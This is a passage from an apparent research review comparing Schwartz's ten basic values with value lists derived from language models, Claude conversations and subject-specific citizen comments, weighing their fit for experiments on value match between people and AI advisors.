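The new category differs in kind from Schwartz's. Usability is a quality people want in a tool, and hardly anyone treats it as a guiding principle in life, so it isn't a basic value by his definition. Some of the sorting also looks forced. Shen and colleagues placed factuality under self-direction and accuracy under achievement, but an AI that gets its facts right isn't expressing a wish for independence or success. They also placed transparency under human-likeness, although people aren't especially transparent.

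Experimenters still need to measure how accurate, easy to use and transparent participants find an AI advisor, because these qualities can affect the results. If the advisor seems more accurate when it argues from security than when it argues from stimulation, participants may trust it more for that reason, whatever their own values. A few separate questions would reveal this without changing the list of ten values.

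### A list from models' own words

Ye and colleagues instead looked for values in text from language models. They borrowed an assumption from some psychologists that the values that matter to people show up in their vocabulary, so researchers can find them by collecting words. One model picked out statements that expressed values, and another named the values behind them. This produced 1,183 different values, which the researchers cut to 123, partly by removing near-duplicates.

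They then had a model write a request for advice about each value and put all 123 requests to 33 models, each with 21 different prompts. Another model scored the replies. An analysis of which values rose and fell together produced five factors. The last column gives the Schwartz value most strongly correlated with each factor.

| Factor | Examples | Strongest link with Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|
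| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence (.65) |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security (−.78) |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, prudence | Security (.62) |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, achievement | Achievement (.66) |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism (.47) |

Most of this list resembles Schwartz's values. Risk-taking and rule-following conflict much as openness and conservation do, and the five factors form a rough circle, as his values do. Some of the resemblance may come from the prompts, since 20 of the 21 were value anchor prompts from Rozen and colleagues' study of Schwartz's values. Rationality is the main addition, and it is more notable because it emerged from prompts designed around a theory that doesn't include it.

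Ye and colleagues compared their factors with Schwartz's values in several tests.

| Test | Five factors | Four higher-order values | Ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | .68 | .56 | .23 |
| Error of fit, RMSEA (lower is better) | .12 | .10 | .11 |
| Correctly predicting which of two models is safer | 87% | 81% | 74% |

In another test, a model trained with the five factors gave less harmful answers than one trained with the ten values (−1.26 versus −1.40, where higher is better) and was about equally helpful.

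The five factors did better on most measures, but none of the lists reached .90 on the fit index, the usual standard for a good fit. The comparison of fit also favoured the five factors, because Ye and colleagues derived them from half of the same data and removed values that didn't fit clearly. To represent Schwartz's theory, they had a program sort the 123 values under his headings by similarity of meaning, which is a poor substitute for questions written to measure his values. The safety predictions varied by 9 percentage points for the five factors and 15 for the four higher-order values, so the 6-point gap between the two sets is not reliable.

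A list of values made for models also leaves the moral question open. When the team used people's choices of replies to calculate training targets for the five factors, self-competence got the maximum target. Yet models that scored higher on self-competence tended to be less safe.

### Four axes from Claude's conversations

Anthropic has studied the values that its Claude models express to real users. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 values and sorted them into five groups: practical, epistemic (about knowledge), social, protective and personal. In July 2026, *Claude’s values across models and languages* reduced the 3,307 values to a few axes.

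The researchers first merged similar values, which left 339. A Claude model then marked which of these appeared in each of 309,815 conversations where users asked for something subjective, such as advice about a job. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and 20 languages. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, the researchers looked for values that tended to appear together and found four axes.

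| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–rigor | Positivity, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor–execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Focus on results, optimization |

Caution has something in common with security, and a focus on results with achievement, but none of the axes corresponds to either of Schwartz's.

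The method partly explains the difference. Many of the 339 labels describe qualities of a reply, such as brevity, rather than goals in life. The adjustments also remove much of the variation that Schwartz's values might account for. For example, if Claude expresses tradition mainly when users ask about religious customs, adjusting for the topic removes most of the variation in that value before the researchers look for axes.

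The four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remains after these adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If the 339 values were unrelated and counted equally, any four axes would account for only about 1% (4/339). Still, the axes leave most of the variation unexplained, so they are a rough summary of how Claude's replies differ.

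They also show less reliably than Schwartz's circle which values conflict. More warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution. But The Decoder reports that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

Differences between models were small. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Anthropic notes that the profiles match what its staff and users say about the models. The match is weak confirmation, because a Claude model did the labelling and some of the matching descriptions came from Anthropic itself.

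Experiments on Schwartz's values can best use the axes as a checklist of things to keep equal across texts. An AI that argues from benevolence will easily sound warmer than one that argues from achievement, and participants may prefer it for its warmth. Pilot readers could rate each text for warmth, rigor, caution and depth as well as for the intended value.

### General values or values for one subject

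A general list may also be too abstract for practical decisions. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues developed Axies, a method for finding the values that matter in one context, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*. Each member of a small group reads opinions on a subject and lists the values behind them. A program chooses each new opinion to be as different as possible from those already shown, so that nobody has to read them all. The group then merges the lists.

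Two groups of three people tried the method on comments by Dutch citizens about easing Covid-19 restrictions and about one municipality's energy policy. The values they listed for Covid included mental health and economic security, and those for energy included landscape preservation and energy independence.

Another 74 people helped compare these lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students with a background in policy rated how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They rated the subject-specific values higher than Schwartz's (Cliff's delta of +0.66 for Covid and +0.92 for energy). The other 72, all online workers, judged how clear the values were and marked the ones they saw in citizens' comments. They marked the subject-specific values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where those values applied, though agreement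 was low for every list.

Schwartz's values were clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the Covid values. Workers could easily tell self-direction from conformity, rating the difference 5 out of 5, but they rated the difference between tradition and conformity only 1.67. Both results fit Schwartz's circular model, which places tradition next to conformity and self-direction opposite them.

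The evidence that specific values help policymakers is thin, since it comes from two raters who discussed their disagreements before giving final ratings. It is also unsurprising that values drawn from comments about energy suit decisions about energy. Such lists don't transfer well between topics, and the energy values were much less useful than the Covid values for decisions about Covid. Another disadvantage is that the two groups produced somewhat different lists from the same comments.

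Researchers can combine the two kinds of list. Liscio and colleagues found that universalism and self-direction each overlapped with several energy values, so an experimenter could use landscape preservation as a concrete example of universalism. But the overlaps were weak overall, and stimulation and tradition barely overlapped with the energy values. An experimenter should check each link with readers and expect some of the ten values to have little relevance to a narrow subject.

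### Is the list Western?

Yun and colleagues chose Schwartz's theory partly because it is meant to apply in all cultures, but they warn that it imposes a "Western-academic structure" and may miss concepts specific to a culture. Their interviews give examples of how culture can affect the answers. One participant found it hard to say whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable", because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican. Another, who is Korean, thought Korean respondents tend to choose answers near the middle of the scale.

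Centring wouldn't correct a preference for middle answers, which shrinks the differences between a person's value scores. Under a match score based on distance, that person would look like someone with mild priorities.

Schwartz's two axes held up in tests across dozens of countries, so the main structure is unlikely to be peculiar to the West. The tests are weaker evidence that no values are missing, because respondents can only rate items that some researcher has thought of.

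Lists made for AI have no comparable record. Ye and colleagues worked only in English. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, raises a similar concern about companies' own statements of values. Particular groups of people write these documents, so the models trained on them may reflect those people's cultures. Pourdavood investigated this by asking Claude 55 World Values Survey questions on which cultures differ widely, both directly and as requests for advice.

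Anthropic found that Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic conversations and the most rigor in English and Russian ones. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality. Anthropic doesn't know how much of this variation comes from uneven training data, or how much of it users would want. Replacing Schwartz's list with one based on a model's replies could therefore introduce cultural differences that are harder to identify.

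### Reasons to keep the ten

The best reason to keep the ten values is that a study of value match needs one list for both the person and the AI. Researchers can score both on benevolence or tradition. Brevity reasonably describes a chatbot's replies but not much of what a user wants from life. Ye and colleagues' factors could in principle describe people, but the team tested them only on models.

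Schwartz's values also come with questionnaires that researchers have used in many countries. The questionnaires have known weaknesses, including the low reliability of the short form. Researchers know how people usually rank the values, so they can tell whether a participant who puts benevolence first is typical. With a new list, they would need a large survey to learn the usual ranking.

The known conflicts between values are just as useful, because someone writing a dilemma can choose opposing values before collecting any data. Using the same values also makes studies easier to compare. Park et al. and Li and Xu both measured participants with versions of the PVQ-21, so the choice of values can't explain differences in their results.

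These advantages matter less when the question isn't about people's basic values. A developer checking whether a new version of an assistant has become more cautious would learn more from Anthropic's axes. A local council planning its energy supply would learn more from residents' views on landscape preservation and energy independence.
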